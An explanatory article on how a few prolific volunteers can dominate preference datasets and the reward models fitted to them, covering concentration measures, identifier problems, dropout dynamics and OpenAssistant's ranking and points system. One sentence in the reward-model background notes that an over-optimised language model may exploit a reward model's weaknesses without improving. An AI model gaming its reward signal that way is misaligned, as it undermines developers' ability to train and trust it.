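# Participation inequality in volunteer preference datasets: how a few contributors can dominate a reward model

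## Background: from volunteers' ratings to a reward model, and how concentration is measured

In projects that rely on volunteers, a small share of participants tends to contribute most of the work. This is called participation inequality, and it can affect preference datasets, which collect people's judgements about which of two or more AI outputs is better, or how good a single output is. Developers fit a statistical model, called a reward model, to those judgements and use its scores for new outputs to train other AI systems. If a few people supplied most of the judgements, the scores may favour the outputs those people prefer, even if thousands signed up.

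A volunteer here is someone who chooses to judge model outputs without pay. Volunteers have no quota, so each may give one rating or several thousand. The most popular language models instead get their preference data from professional workforces, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on the subject. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Volunteer projects with public logs are therefore among the few places where an outsider can count how many ratings each person gave.

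### From judgements to scores

A typical record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two outputs and a person's judgment of which output is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example in which the prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the person preferred that answer. Such a judgment only compares the two outputs, which may both be right or both be wrong.

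Projects also collect graded verdicts, for instance on a five-step scale from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better", and absolute ratings, such as a score from 1 to 5 for a single output. Much of this detail is lost before training, because the reward model usually receives only pairs of outputs marked with a winner and a loser. Lambert notes that even early work with an eight-step scale reduced the answers to a binary signal, and that developers can turn absolute ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated output with a lower-rated one.

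The reward model itself takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Developers often build it from an existing language model by removing the final layer, which predicts the next word, and putting in its place a layer that produces a single score. To connect scores with verdicts they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference between their scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the two scores:

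P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's probability to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. Adding ten points to every output's score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

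Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that the verdicts people actually gave come out as probable as possible. For n comparisons, the training procedure maximises

(1/n) × the sum, over all n comparisons, of log P(winner preferred to loser)

Suppose the half-trained model scores the winner of some comparison one point above the loser. That comparison adds log 0.73, or −0.31, to the sum. If the model instead scored the winner one point below the loser, the comparison would add −1.31, and training would make a larger correction.

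The sum has no entry for the person behind a comparison. Each verdict counts once, whoever gave it. This is pooled training, and under it a contributor who made 500 of 1,000 comparisons accounts for half the terms. (A contributor is the person, or in practice the account or identifier, behind a set of ratings.)

Once fitted, the reward model scores a language model's answers in place of people, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, an over-optimised model may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the same list of pairs.

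The Bradley–Terry formula is also used to rank AI systems. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Here each model gets a single score for all its answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) puts these scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds in favor of the higher-scoring model.

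### Four ways to describe concentration

In a hypothetical project, ten people supply a total of 100 ratings. From least to most active, they give 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 10, 20 and 50.

The simplest measure is the top share, the fraction of all ratings that the most active contributors supply. Here the top person supplies 50%, the top two 70% and the top three 80%. The cut-off can be a number of people (the top 50) or a percentage of them (the top 1%), and the choice matters more than it seems to.

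The Lorenz curve removes the need for a cut-off. It plots the cumulative share of ratings as contributors are added from least to most active. In the invented project, the cumulative shares are 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 14, 20, 30, 50 and 100%. The less active half of the contributors produced 9% of the ratings, and the nine least active produced half. If everyone had given ten ratings, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The further it falls below that diagonal, the more unequal the project.

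The Gini coefficient condenses the sag into one number:

G = 1 − 2 × (area under the Lorenz curve)

Joining the ten points with straight lines gives an area of 0.184, so G = 1 − 2(0.184) = 0.632. A value of 0 means everyone contributes equally. The upper limit for n people is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten people and nearly 1 for thousands.

The effective number of contributors starts from each person's share s of the ratings:

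effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The ten people's squared shares add up to 0.3084, and 1 divided by 0.3084 is 3.24. The project is therefore as concentrated as one in which slightly more than three people contributed equally. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so the top contributor accounts for 0.25 of the 0.3084, while the three people with one rating each add 0.0003 together. Ecologists call this quantity the inverse Simpson index, and a closely related calculation gives the effective sample size of weighted survey data.

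If the project were duplicated, so that twenty people gave 200 ratings in the same pattern, the Gini coefficient would stay at 0.632 and the top 10% would still give half the ratings. The effective number would double to 6.5, because it grows with the size of the crowd, while the Gini coefficient measures only how unevenly the work is split.

### Why the measures can disagree

Speech corpora are a good public example because some release an identifier with every recording. The contributions are clips of people reading sentences aloud, but concentration is calculated the same way. *Neyshekar* (Amirivojdan, Nadiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of read Persian and compares it with the Persian part of Common Voice, Mozilla's volunteer project for collecting speech in many languages.

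| | Neyshekar | Persian Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors (identifiers) | 190 | 4,338 |
| Median clips per contributor | 129 | 8 |
| Most clips from one contributor | 5,935 | 20,949 |
| Contributors with under a minute of audio | 17.9% | 63.9% |
| Top 10 contributors' share of hours | 35.6% | 31.7% |
| Contributors who supply half the hours | 23 | 27 |
| Gini coefficient (hours) | 0.657 | 0.871 |
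| Effective number of contributors | 46 | 70 |

Common Voice is much more unequal than the other corpus by the Gini coefficient, but somewhat less concentrated by the top-10 share, the number of people behind half the hours, and the effective number of contributors. The results differ partly because nearly two thirds of the Common Voice identifiers supplied less than a minute of audio each. These tiny contributions raise the Gini coefficient but barely change the sum of squared shares, which determines the effective number. Common Voice also has 23 times as many identifiers, so even a small fraction of them forms a larger group of main contributors. Amirivojdan and colleagues describe their own corpus as less concentrated, which is true only by the Gini coefficient, though they acknowledge that Common Voice has a greater variety of speakers.

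Datasets with similar Gini coefficients can also have cores of very different sizes. In *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026), Xu, Wu and Chang analysed posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and checked whether a few prolific accounts had produced the stereotypes about humans they found there. The Gini coefficient over authors was 0.653, almost exactly the same as Neyshekar's, but the effective number of authors was 251, more than five times Neyshekar's.

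Pashto Common Voice is even more unequal. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.941 across 6,654 identifiers. This figure is not strictly comparable with the Persian ones because it is based on numbers of clips rather than hours. It also covers only the 687,158 clips that had passed review by other volunteers, with another 1.57 million still waiting. The paper gives no effective number, so the size of the Pashto core is unknown and could be anywhere from a dozen people to a few hundred.

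For a reward model trained on pooled data, the top share and the effective number are probably more useful than the Gini coefficient, because they depend on how much of the data comes from a few people. A high Gini coefficient may only mean that many visitors tried the site once. None of these measures shows whether the most active people judge differently from everyone else, and if they don't, a concentrated dataset need not be skewed.

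### Who counts as a contributor

The measures described so far all assume a known list of people. In practice, someone has to decide who is on that list, and the decision can change the result a lot.

Start with those who signed up and did nothing. Add ten silent members to the invented project and the Lorenz curve runs flat for the first half of its length. In general, if n of N registered members contributed anything, and G is the Gini coefficient among those n, the coefficient over all N is

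1 − (n/N) × (1 − G)

which here gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.816, up from 0.632, although nobody has rated anything more or less. The share of the "top 10%" rises from 50% to 70%, since the top tenth now consists of two people. The effective number stays at 3.24, because a share of zero adds nothing to the sum.

Including registered members with no accepted contributions affects the Gini coefficient more in some projects than in others. Neyshekar had 198 registered contributors, eight of whom have no accepted recording in the release, and including those eight would raise its coefficient only from 0.657 to 0.671. In online support groups, the share of members who contribute nothing can be much larger. *Employing the Gini coefficient to measure participation inequality* (van Mierlo, Hyatt and Ching, 2016) studied four health programmes with 78,903 registered members, of whom 15,181 (19.2%) ever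 posted. Its coefficients cover only the people who posted in each quarter, so they exclude members who never posted. The study also sorted posters into fifths before calculating the coefficients, which hides differences within each fifth. For both reasons, its values (0.15 to 0.37) are not comparable with the speech figures.

The best-known rule of thumb about online communities has the same ambiguity. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014) describes the 90-9-1 principle, in which 90% of members only read, 9% contribute a little, and 1% create the vast majority of the content. Among contributors alone, that 1% is the top 10%. Two projects that report the output of their "top 1%" may therefore be describing quite different groups if only one of them counts readers.

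The other difficulty is that identifiers do not always correspond one-to-one with people. According to a reply in the Mozilla forum thread *Data distribution among sets*, Common Voice gives people who log in a fixed identifier and everyone else a new one each session. One person can also open several accounts. Conversely, several people share an identifier when a family or a class records under one login.

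Two studies have estimated how often more than one person shares an identifier. Zhang, Farhadipour and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Reducing Speaker Heterogeneity within the Common Voice Corpus*, used a voice-recognition model to compare one recording from each identifier with the identifier's other recordings. They then had human listeners judge a sample of pairs, and used the judgments to set a cut-off below which two voices probably belonged to different people. Of 123,737 identifiers in 76 languages, about 8% had more than a tenth of their recordings below the cut-off. The listeners agreed only moderately, so the 8% is a rough figure. Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues (2026), in *TidyVoice*, found that 433 of 4,907 identifiers appearing in more than one language, about 9%, probably belonged to different people in different languages.

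People who hold several identifiers have received less attention. Earlier cleaning methods often overlooked them, according to Lin, Šterns and colleagues (2026) in *Identity Disambiguation in Common Voice*. This gap is a bigger problem for studying concentration, because splitting one person into several makes a project look more equal than it is. Suppose the top contributor in the invented project never logs in, and the 50 ratings arrive under five identifiers with ten ratings each. The log then lists fourteen contributors, the top share falls from 50% to 20%, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.632 to 0.380, and the effective number rises from 3.2 to 9.2. Several people sharing one identifier would distort the figures in the opposite direction.

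A Persian audiobook corpus illustrates how large the effect can be in real data. *ParsVoice* (2025) had no reliable list of speakers, so it used software to group recordings by voice similarity. The same recordings gave 921 speakers and an effective number of 64 under a lenient rule for merging groups, and 2,448 speakers and an effective number of 466 under a strict rule. The paper uses a rule in between, which gives 1,815 speakers and an effective number of 142, and warns against reading the 1,815 as a verified count of people.

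Chatbot Arena's public log identifies voters by a code that its operators derive from the network address. The operators don't consistently distinguish addresses from people. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) mentions 53,000 votes from 19,000 unique IP addresses, then describes the conversations in the release as coming from over 13,000 "users". Chen and colleagues, who worked with 491,867 of these identifiers, caution that each one tracks a device or network rather than a person. Staff who share an office connection can therefore appear as one very active voter, while someone who votes from home, from work and on a phone can appear as three less active ones.

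## Why a few people do most of the work in volunteer projects

The website usability consultant Jakob Nielsen popularized the 90-9-1 rule in *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality* (2006). Under this rule, 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally, and 1% are very active. Nielsen credited the first in-depth study of the phenomenon to Will Hill, his colleague at Bell Communications Research in the early 1990s. Hill later co-wrote a large quantitative analysis of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, dated 1998 (AcaWiki, *The dynamics of mass interaction*).

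Nielsen meant the numbers loosely. *Participation Inequality* (2008), a blog post about the rule, pointed out that Nielsen's article put blog readers at 95% and occasional contributors at 5%. Nielsen also cited a study of more than 2 million Usenet messages, which were spread much more evenly among posters. People who posted only once wrote 27% of the messages, and the most active 3% of posters wrote 25%.

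The measured share of members who never post can be well below 90%. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 56% of the 6.5 million registered accounts had never posted a question or an answer by August 2016. Counting visitors without an account would raise that figure.

The 1% has held up better. Applied to contributors alone, the rule predicts that the top 10% supply most of the work.

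### What studies have measured

*Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) measured how often readers saw each editor's words. Each time someone opened a page, an editor earned one credit for every word of theirs still on it. *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) counted classifications on Zooniverse, a platform where volunteers help scientists sort data. Coding one image, for example, is one classification. *Investigating Ortega Hypothesis in Q&A Portals* (Chhabra and Iyengar, 2019) counted posts on Stack Overflow.

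| Project | Contributors counted | Most active group | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, 2002–2006 | 4.2 million editors | Top 10% by edits | 86% of word views |
| English Wikipedia, 2002–2006 | 4.2 million editors | Top 0.1% by edits (about 4,200) | 44% of word views |
| Seven Zooniverse projects, first 180 days | 100,386 users | Top 10% in each project | 71–88% of classifications (mean 79%) |
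| Stack Overflow, to August 2016 | About 2.8 million accounts with a post | Top 1% by posts | 50.5% of answers, 17.5% of questions |

All these figures leave out people who only read. The Gini coefficients for the Zooniverse projects run from 0.77 to 0.91, a range that includes the 0.871 for Persian Common Voice. Crowdsourcing Week (2015) gave a higher figure for the top 10%'s share of the work on Zooniverse, over 90%, but it covers the whole platform, with 1.3 million registered contributors, rather than the first six months of single projects. Adding up people's work over several projects and years could easily raise the share, as could counting people who registered and did nothing.

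On Zooniverse, volunteers differ mainly in whether they come back. On average, 73% of a project's users took part on only one day, and together they supplied 15% of the classifications.

Concentration also changes as a project grows. In *Power of the Few vs. Wisdom of the Crowd*, Kittur, Chi and colleagues (2007) followed Wikipedia's 967 administrators, experienced editors whom their peers had selected for extra powers. The administrators' share of all edits peaked at 59% in late 2002 and dropped to 10% by mid-2006. Their monthly edits mostly kept rising, but the number of occasional editors rose much faster. On del.icio.us, a site for sharing bookmarks, the heaviest users' share fell from 78% to 27%.

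Priedhorsky and colleagues, looking at the same encyclopaedia over nearly the same years, concluded that the top 0.1% of contributors were becoming more dominant. The two findings are compatible because the administrators are a fixed list of people, whereas the top 0.1% becomes a larger group as the number of contributors grows. The studies also used different measures. When measured by words changed instead of edits made, the administrators' share held at about 30% through 2005. Some of the later decline is an artefact, since people who joined in 2006 had not yet had time to become administrators.

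### People differ in interest and free time

Some volunteers care more about a project than others, have more free evenings or work faster, and these advantages multiply. Someone who visits twice as often as another person, stays twice as long and works twice as fast produces eight times as much. When many such factors multiply, the totals tend towards a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most people end up with small totals and a few with very large ones.

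*Diversity of Online Community Activities* (2008) found this pattern on Essembly, a site where members voted on political statements. Among 4,719 active users, the logarithm of actions per day had a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1.70. The median user therefore took about one action a day, while a user two standard deviations higher took about 31. If everyone had stayed on the site equally long, these differences in pace would still have given the top 10% of users about 66% of all actions, with a Gini coefficient of 0.77.

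Most users tried Essembly only briefly. A user's total votes depend on their voting rate multiplied by how long they stay, and because both are unequal, the distribution of votes per person has an even longer tail. Length of stay varies widely on other sites too. Ciampaglia and Vancheri, in *Empirical Analysis of User Participation in Online Communities*, found that editors' active periods in five large Wikipedias fit a mixture of two lognormal distributions, as one might expect if brief visitors and long-term editors were separate groups.

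Speed seems to matter least; the top contributors differed mostly in how many hours they put in. In six of the seven Zooniverse projects, the top 10% worked faster, but on average they needed only 14% less time per classification. They typically had no such advantage on their first day, so Sauermann and Franzoni attribute it to learning rather than talent. This finding doesn't show whether practice also makes people better judges of AI outputs.

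### The chance of quitting falls as contributions accumulate

A heavy tail can also arise among people who start out identical. In 2008 Dennis Wilkinson examined Wikipedia, Essembly, the news site Digg and the bug-tracking system Bugzilla. On each of them, the chance that a person stopped was inversely proportional to the number of contributions that person had already made. Bild, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregate Characterization of User Behavior in Twitter and Analysis of the Retweet Graph*, write the rule as

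P(stop after x contributions) = (α − 1) / x

where α is a constant that differs between sites and kinds of contribution.

If 10,000 volunteers each give a first rating and α is 1.5, the chance of stopping after that rating is one in two, so 5,000 give a second. The chance of stopping after the second is one in four, so 3,750 give a third. After the third it is one in six, so 3,125 give a fourth. The table continues the calculation and compares it with a project whose volunteers have a 2% chance of stopping after every rating.

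| Ratings | People who give at least that many, if the chance of stopping is 0.5/x | People who give at least that many, if it is always 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| 10 | 1,855 | 8,337 |
| 100 | 566 | 1,353 |
| 1,000 | 178 | 0 |

Far more volunteers reach a hundred ratings under the constant rule than under Wilkinson's, but almost none reach a thousand. With Wilkinson's rule, half the volunteers quit immediately, and the rest become steadily less likely to quit.

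Suppose the project accepts at most 1,000 ratings from each volunteer. It then collects about 357,000 ratings. The 178 people who reach the limit (1.8% of the volunteers) supply half of them, and the top 10% supply 91%. The 5,000 people who give a single rating supply 1.4%. All 10,000 volunteers started with the same odds, so these differences are due only to luck.

The distribution follows from the rule in a few lines. Let G(x) be the fraction of people who make at least x contributions. The rule makes G shrink at a relative rate of (α − 1)/x:

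−G′(x) / G(x) = (α − 1) / x

The solution is G(x) ∝ x^(−(α−1)), and differentiating it gives the fraction who stop at exactly x:

p(x) ∝ x^(−α)

This is a power law, so multiplying x by ten always divides G by the same factor. For α = 1.5, that factor is the square root of ten, or about 3.2. The table shows almost exactly this drop between 100 and 1,000 ratings.

Wilkinson linked a higher α to more effort, because people give up sooner on harder tasks. The estimates were 1.47 for votes on Essembly, 1.53 for votes on Digg, 1.98 for comments on Bugzilla and 2.28 for Wikipedia edits. After ten contributions, a voter with α = 1.5 has a 5% chance of stopping, and a Wikipedia editor has a 12.8% chance. A lower α also means a longer tail. If rating two AI outputs takes about as little effort as voting on a news story, a few people should therefore be especially likely to dominate rating projects,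 though reading two long answers carefully takes much more effort.

The rule could arise because contributing makes people more attached, which Wilkinson called participation momentum, or because the people most likely to quit leave early. Counts of contributions cannot prove the first explanation, because the second would produce the same decline. Suppose half the volunteers always have a 50% chance of stopping after each contribution and the other half always have a 1% chance. Across the whole group, the chance of stopping falls from 25.5% after the first contribution to 2.6% after the sixth, because by then nearly all the volunteers with a 50% chance have left. Real projects probably combine both processes.

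Wilkinson's rule also underestimates how often the most prolific contributors quit. Bild and colleagues studied 525,779 Twitter accounts that had fallen silent and found that the chance of quitting after x tweets was close to 0.32/x^0.83, which falls more slowly than the rule implies. After 10,000 tweets the chance is about 1 in 6,500, whereas the rule, fitted to the same accounts, gives 1 in 18,500. Extremely prolific people are therefore rarer than a power law would predict. Volunteers who stay may also slow down. Among Zooniverse users with at least seven active days, the average gap between visits grew from 5.2 days after the first to 8.3 days after the sixth.

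### Recognition goes to people who are already active

Attention from other users is one possible source of momentum. Wu, Wilkinson and Huberman (2009), in *Feedback loops of attention in peer production*, analysed 2.7 million Digg stories and 9.9 million YouTube videos. In their model, a contributor carries on only if the latest submission gets enough attention. If every submission has the same chance of success, the chance of stopping is constant and the tail is thin, as in the right-hand column of the table above. But if attention grows in proportion to the number of past submissions, x, the chance of stopping shrinks roughly as 1/x, which is Wilkinson's rule.

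The data matched that second assumption fairly well. Average attention rose roughly in line with the number of earlier submissions, apparently because prolific contributors had more followers. Contributors also tended to get less attention shortly before they stopped. Among 30,157 Digg users who stopped after submitting at least five stories, over 4% of the fifth-last stories had become popular, but only 2% of the last ones. This is a correlation, and users who are losing interest may submit weaker stories before leaving.

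Comparing two chatbot answers doesn't earn a person followers, so a rating project that wants to offer recognition has to create it. Many sites use points, badges, special privileges or public rankings, and OpenAssistant awarded points. Chhabra and Iyengar cite earlier studies in which such rewards changed how much people contributed and what kinds of contributions they made. They argue that most schemes are designed with the most active users in mind. Rewards that depend on rank, such as the lists of top contributors on Amazon and Yahoo Answers, discourage people who have no hope of reaching the top. A leaderboard could therefore increase both a project's output and the share of it that comes from a few people, but Chhabra and Iyengar did not measure that effect.

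### Power law or lognormal

Differences between people lead most naturally to a lognormal distribution, and the quitting rule leads to a power law. It is seldom possible to tell from the shape of the data which process was at work. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal curves downwards. The wider the lognormal, the gentler the curve, and the two differ most at the far end, where there are only a handful of people to count.

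The fitting method can hide the bend completely. Wilkinson grouped contributors into bins with equal numbers of people, which puts the whole sparse upper end into one wide bin. When Bild and colleagues applied this method to their Twitter data, a power law passed the test easily, even though the true curve clearly bent away from it. They suspect the same happened with Wilkinson's results, so his estimates of α are best read as rough comparisons.

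Tenorio-Fornés, Arroyo and Hassan (2022), in *Participation in wiki communities*, used better methods on a much larger collection. They compared five candidate distributions on each of the 6,676 wikis on the hosting site Fandom that had at least 100 registered contributors in November 2018. They could not rule out a power law in 83% of the wikis, but in 42% some other distribution fitted significantly better. The best candidate overall was a truncated power law, x^(−α) multiplied by e^(−λx), which behaves like a power law for ordinary contributors and then drops faster among the most active. In 97% of the wikis, none of the other four distributions fitted significantly better than the truncated power law, but it fitted significantly better than all four in only 9%. In more than 80%, no other candidate fitted significantly better than the lognormal. Sample size is part of the reason the distributions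 are hard to tell apart, since with some lognormal data the usual test needs around 300 contributors to reject a power law.

The distinction matters for forecasts, because a power law fitted to a small project will tend to overstate how active the busiest person will be once the project is ten times larger. For a dataset that already exists, the top share and the effective number of contributors can be calculated directly from the log, without fitting a curve.

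### Is the core a problem or the reason these projects work?

Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said that 2.5% of registered users had made half the edits as of December 2004, and that he spent a lot of time listening to the top four or five hundred. The programmer Aaron Swartz countered in 2006 that much of the text came from people who edited rarely, while the regulars mostly tidied up. Kittur and colleagues tested this by counting words. Editors with fewer than 100 edits added 0.86 words for every word they removed, while those with over 10,000 added 1.81, which suggests that the regulars were writing as well as tidying.

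Kittur and colleagues think Wikipedia would probably have failed without its early core of contributors. A new encyclopaedia offers casual visitors little, and someone has to write enough articles and rules to make small contributions worthwhile. Techdirt's *Slate Discovers The Power Law* makes a simpler defence, which is that even 1% of Wikipedia's users is tens of thousands of people, more than any commercial encyclopaedia could employ. That argument depends on scale, so it is weak for a project whose most active 1% is a dozen volunteers.

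Chhabra and Iyengar, by contrast, concluded that Stack Overflow could not do without its occasional users. The least active 95% of posters asked 56% of the questions, and without questions the experts would have nothing to answer. Casual users' answers were not much worse either. Those from the least active half of posters averaged 2.3 votes, compared with 2.9 for the top 1%.

A core group of contributors can also keep other people out. Tenorio-Fornés and colleagues mention elitism and burnout as possible reasons why wikis have fewer very active editors than a power law predicts, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

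On the whole, defenders of unequal participation have the better case when the goal is a large amount of work that other people can check. If a few hundred volunteers classify most of the galaxies correctly, astronomers lose little from the imbalance. The defenders' case is weaker when the product is supposed to represent the crowd.

### A fact can be corrected, but a taste cannot

Wikipedia can work with a dominant core of editors partly because anyone can undo anyone else's mistakes. Priedhorsky and colleagues identified about 2.1 million incidents of damage, such as deleted text, nonsense or false statements. They estimated that editors repaired 42% of them before more than one reader had seen the page, though 11% lasted for over 100 views. An editor who finds a wrong date can look up the right one and correct it, however many edits the person who wrote it has made.

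Volunteers can also check some preference judgments for errors, such as when one answer names the wrong president of South Africa. But people also choose between answers for their length, tone, politeness or style, and a volunteer who prefers short answers has not made an error that someone else could correct. Other people's ratings of the same outputs can outnumber that preference only if there are enough of them, and in a project where a few people do most of the work, the occasional contributors supply few.

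Wikipedia editors also have disputes of this kind. When three judges examined 676 revisions that other editors had reversed, they classed 403 as damaged. Many of the rest involved disagreements over content or editors undoing their own work. Wikipedia's editors can debate and revise a page until one version remains, but preference datasets usually have no such stage, and pooled training uses every rating. If the 178 people in the quitting example all happened to like long answers, half of the 357,000 ratings would reflect that preference, and later volunteers could not remove it.

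## OpenAssistant and other community-built datasets

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project, linked to the open-source AI organisation LAION, that tried to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. From January 2023, volunteers used its website to write both sides of conversations between a user and an AI assistant, and to judge messages that others had written. The first release contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, collected up to 12 April 2023. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks.

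That is an average of about 46 tasks per person, but we can tell little from it about how evenly they shared the work. The average would be the same if 600 people had done 1,000 tasks each and everyone else had done about two.

### From a prompt to a ranked reply

An OpenAssistant conversation branches like a tree. One volunteer writes an opening prompt, others write alternative replies to it, and someone playing the user may respond to each reply, which starts another round. One prompt in the dataset is a question about why we can't divide by zero.

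Three volunteers reviewed each new prompt. They checked it for spam and for problems such as hate speech or personal information, and rated it on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness.

Writing prompts was a popular task, and the site received far more prompts than volunteers could turn into conversations, so it also drew a limited number at random to continue. Kilcher and colleagues list settings that allowed 100 active conversations at once and stopped requests for new prompts in a language when more than 1,000 were waiting. In the first release, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees (78%) consist of a single waiting prompt. Thirty-five languages with 1,000 prompts each would account for only 35,000, so the limit was probably looser for part of the time. The project did change its settings during collection.

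Volunteers answered each prompt selected in the draw, writing as the assistant. This took more effort than most tasks because a good answer often required some research. Three people reviewed each answer, and another volunteer could then continue the conversation as the user. Under the listed settings, a message could have at most two replies, and the target was nine messages per tree. Finally, three volunteers dragged the competing answers into order of preference.

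Volunteers could choose a type of task or let the site pick one at random, weighted toward the types it needed most. Someone who liked ranking could choose it almost every time. The people who wrote the most messages were not necessarily those who ranked the most, so message counts per person are a poor guide to who supplied the preferences.

OpenAssistant's rankings also differ from most preference data because its volunteers ranked answers that other volunteers had written. For InstructGPT, an earlier assistant from OpenAI, people ranked answers from a language model. An active OpenAssistant contributor could thus influence the reward model both by ranking answers and by writing many of the answers being ranked. The rankings also affected training without a reward model, since the project trained one of its language models to imitate only the top-ranked conversations.

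### How three rankings became one

People often disagree about which answer is better, so the project combined the three rankings of each set of replies before training. It used a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule from 1987 also known as ranked pairs. Suppose three volunteers rank replies A, B and C as follows.

| Volunteer | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
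| Second | B | A | C |
| Third | A | C | B |

The method starts by counting votes for each pair. A beats C by three votes to none, A beats B by two to one, and B beats C by two to one. It then accepts these results one at a time, strongest first, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. None of the results conflict here, so the merged order is A, B, C.

Majority preferences can contradict each other by forming a circle. If three voters ranked the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A. Tideman's method normally resolves a circle by discarding its weakest majority. With three voters and three replies, however, every majority in a circle is two to one, so the outcome depends on how the software orders ties, which Kilcher and colleagues do not describe. With only two replies, as under the listed settings, no circle is possible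 and the method is a simple majority vote.

The project made one comparison for each pair of replies in the merged order. In the example, the reward model would learn that A is better than B, A is better than C, and B is better than C. This reduces the three volunteers' nine pairwise judgements to three. The unanimous judgement on A and C can no longer be distinguished from the two split ones, and the second volunteer's preference for B over A is lost.

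Three independent people ranked each set of replies, so nobody could supply more than a third of the votes on it, but this is weaker protection than it seems. For example, suppose one volunteer ranks every pair of replies and always prefers the longer one, while the other two rankers don't care about length and pick the longer reply half the time. The longer reply gets two thirds of all votes but wins the merged ranking three quarters of the time, since it loses only when both of the other rankers choose the shorter one. The bias towards length would have been smaller if the dataset had kept every vote.

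Merging does help if the other volunteers dislike long replies. If they choose the longer reply only 20% of the time, it still gets 47% of the votes because of the tireless volunteer, but it wins only 36% of the merged rankings. A majority vote therefore limits an unusual taste when most people hold the opposite view, but strengthens it when they have no view. If two of the three rankers belong to a like-minded core, the merged ranking always matches that core's preference.

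### Rules that rewarded volume

OpenAssistant gave volunteers points for completing tasks, with more for demanding ones such as writing an assistant's answer. The points counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, and volunteers with enough points rose to higher levels. The leaderboards covering shorter periods gave newcomers a chance to rank highly, but the all-time leaderboard and the levels favoured people who had already contributed a lot.

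The project rewarded quality as well as quantity. It held back a significant portion of the points until other users had responded to a contribution. An answer earned many more points if others ranked it highly, and could lose points if they marked it as spam or voted it down. Moderators had a "Trollboard" listing the users with the most negative labels, reports and down-votes, and could delete everything a user had written.

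These checks suit written messages better than rankings, because reviewers can see a poor answer, while a careless ranking is counted as one of three votes. Kilcher and colleagues do not describe awarding points for the quality of rankings. If people earned the same points regardless of how carefully they ranked, the leaderboard gave them a reason to hurry.

None of the listed settings limited how many tasks a person could complete. The closest was a maximum of eight unfinished tasks per person within a five-minute window, which would hardly slow someone who finished each task before starting another.

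The lottery kept prolific writers from flooding the site, but it too did little to even out contributions, because it selected prompts rather than people. A volunteer who had written 200 of 1,000 waiting prompts could expect to start about a fifth of the next conversations.

The ranking guidelines may have done more to limit the influence of personal taste. Volunteers were asked to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and to ignore their own beliefs and the length of a reply. The more closely rankers followed these instructions, the less it mattered who they were. Rankers still had to use their judgement, for instance when penalising answers that buried the requested information in superfluous detail. No published test measures how closely the most active rankers followed the guidelines.

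### What the project reported about its most active volunteers

Kilcher and colleagues include a graph of contributions per user and state that a small number of "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the dataset. They expect this to over-represent the values and interests of the most engaged volunteers, and say the effect of the uneven distribution needs further research.

OpenAssistant Conversations reports neither the share of work done by the top contributors nor a Gini coefficient, and its graph of contributions does not separate rankings from other work. It also gives no total for rankings, although the reward model was trained on them. The 461,292 figure refers to quality ratings.

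The project also published no experiment that retrained a model without the busiest volunteers. Its reinforcement-learning models did better than its imitation-only models on some benchmarks and worse on others. Kilcher and colleagues suspect these mixed results were partly due to training the reward model on human-written answers instead of the language model's own. They don't consider whether the concentration of rankings among a few volunteers played a part, and the results can't separate the two explanations.

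OpenAssistant's second release, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, followed in November 2023. It lists 208,584 messages and 13,854 finished trees, but doesn't give the number of volunteers or any figures for the most active ones. The message total grew by about 13,000 a week until the first release and by about 1,600 a week afterwards. If the people who stayed on were mostly regulars, the later data will be more concentrated among a few contributors than the earlier data. But the regulars may have lost interest along with everyone else.

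Concentration may be greatest in the smaller languages. English and Spanish account for 71% of the messages in the first release, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community. Esperanto had 59 messages in the first release and 1,405 in the second, which also has 217 in Bavarian. A few enthusiasts could easily have written all of these. If so, they probably also ranked most of each other's answers, and requiring three rankers would have brought in few outside opinions.

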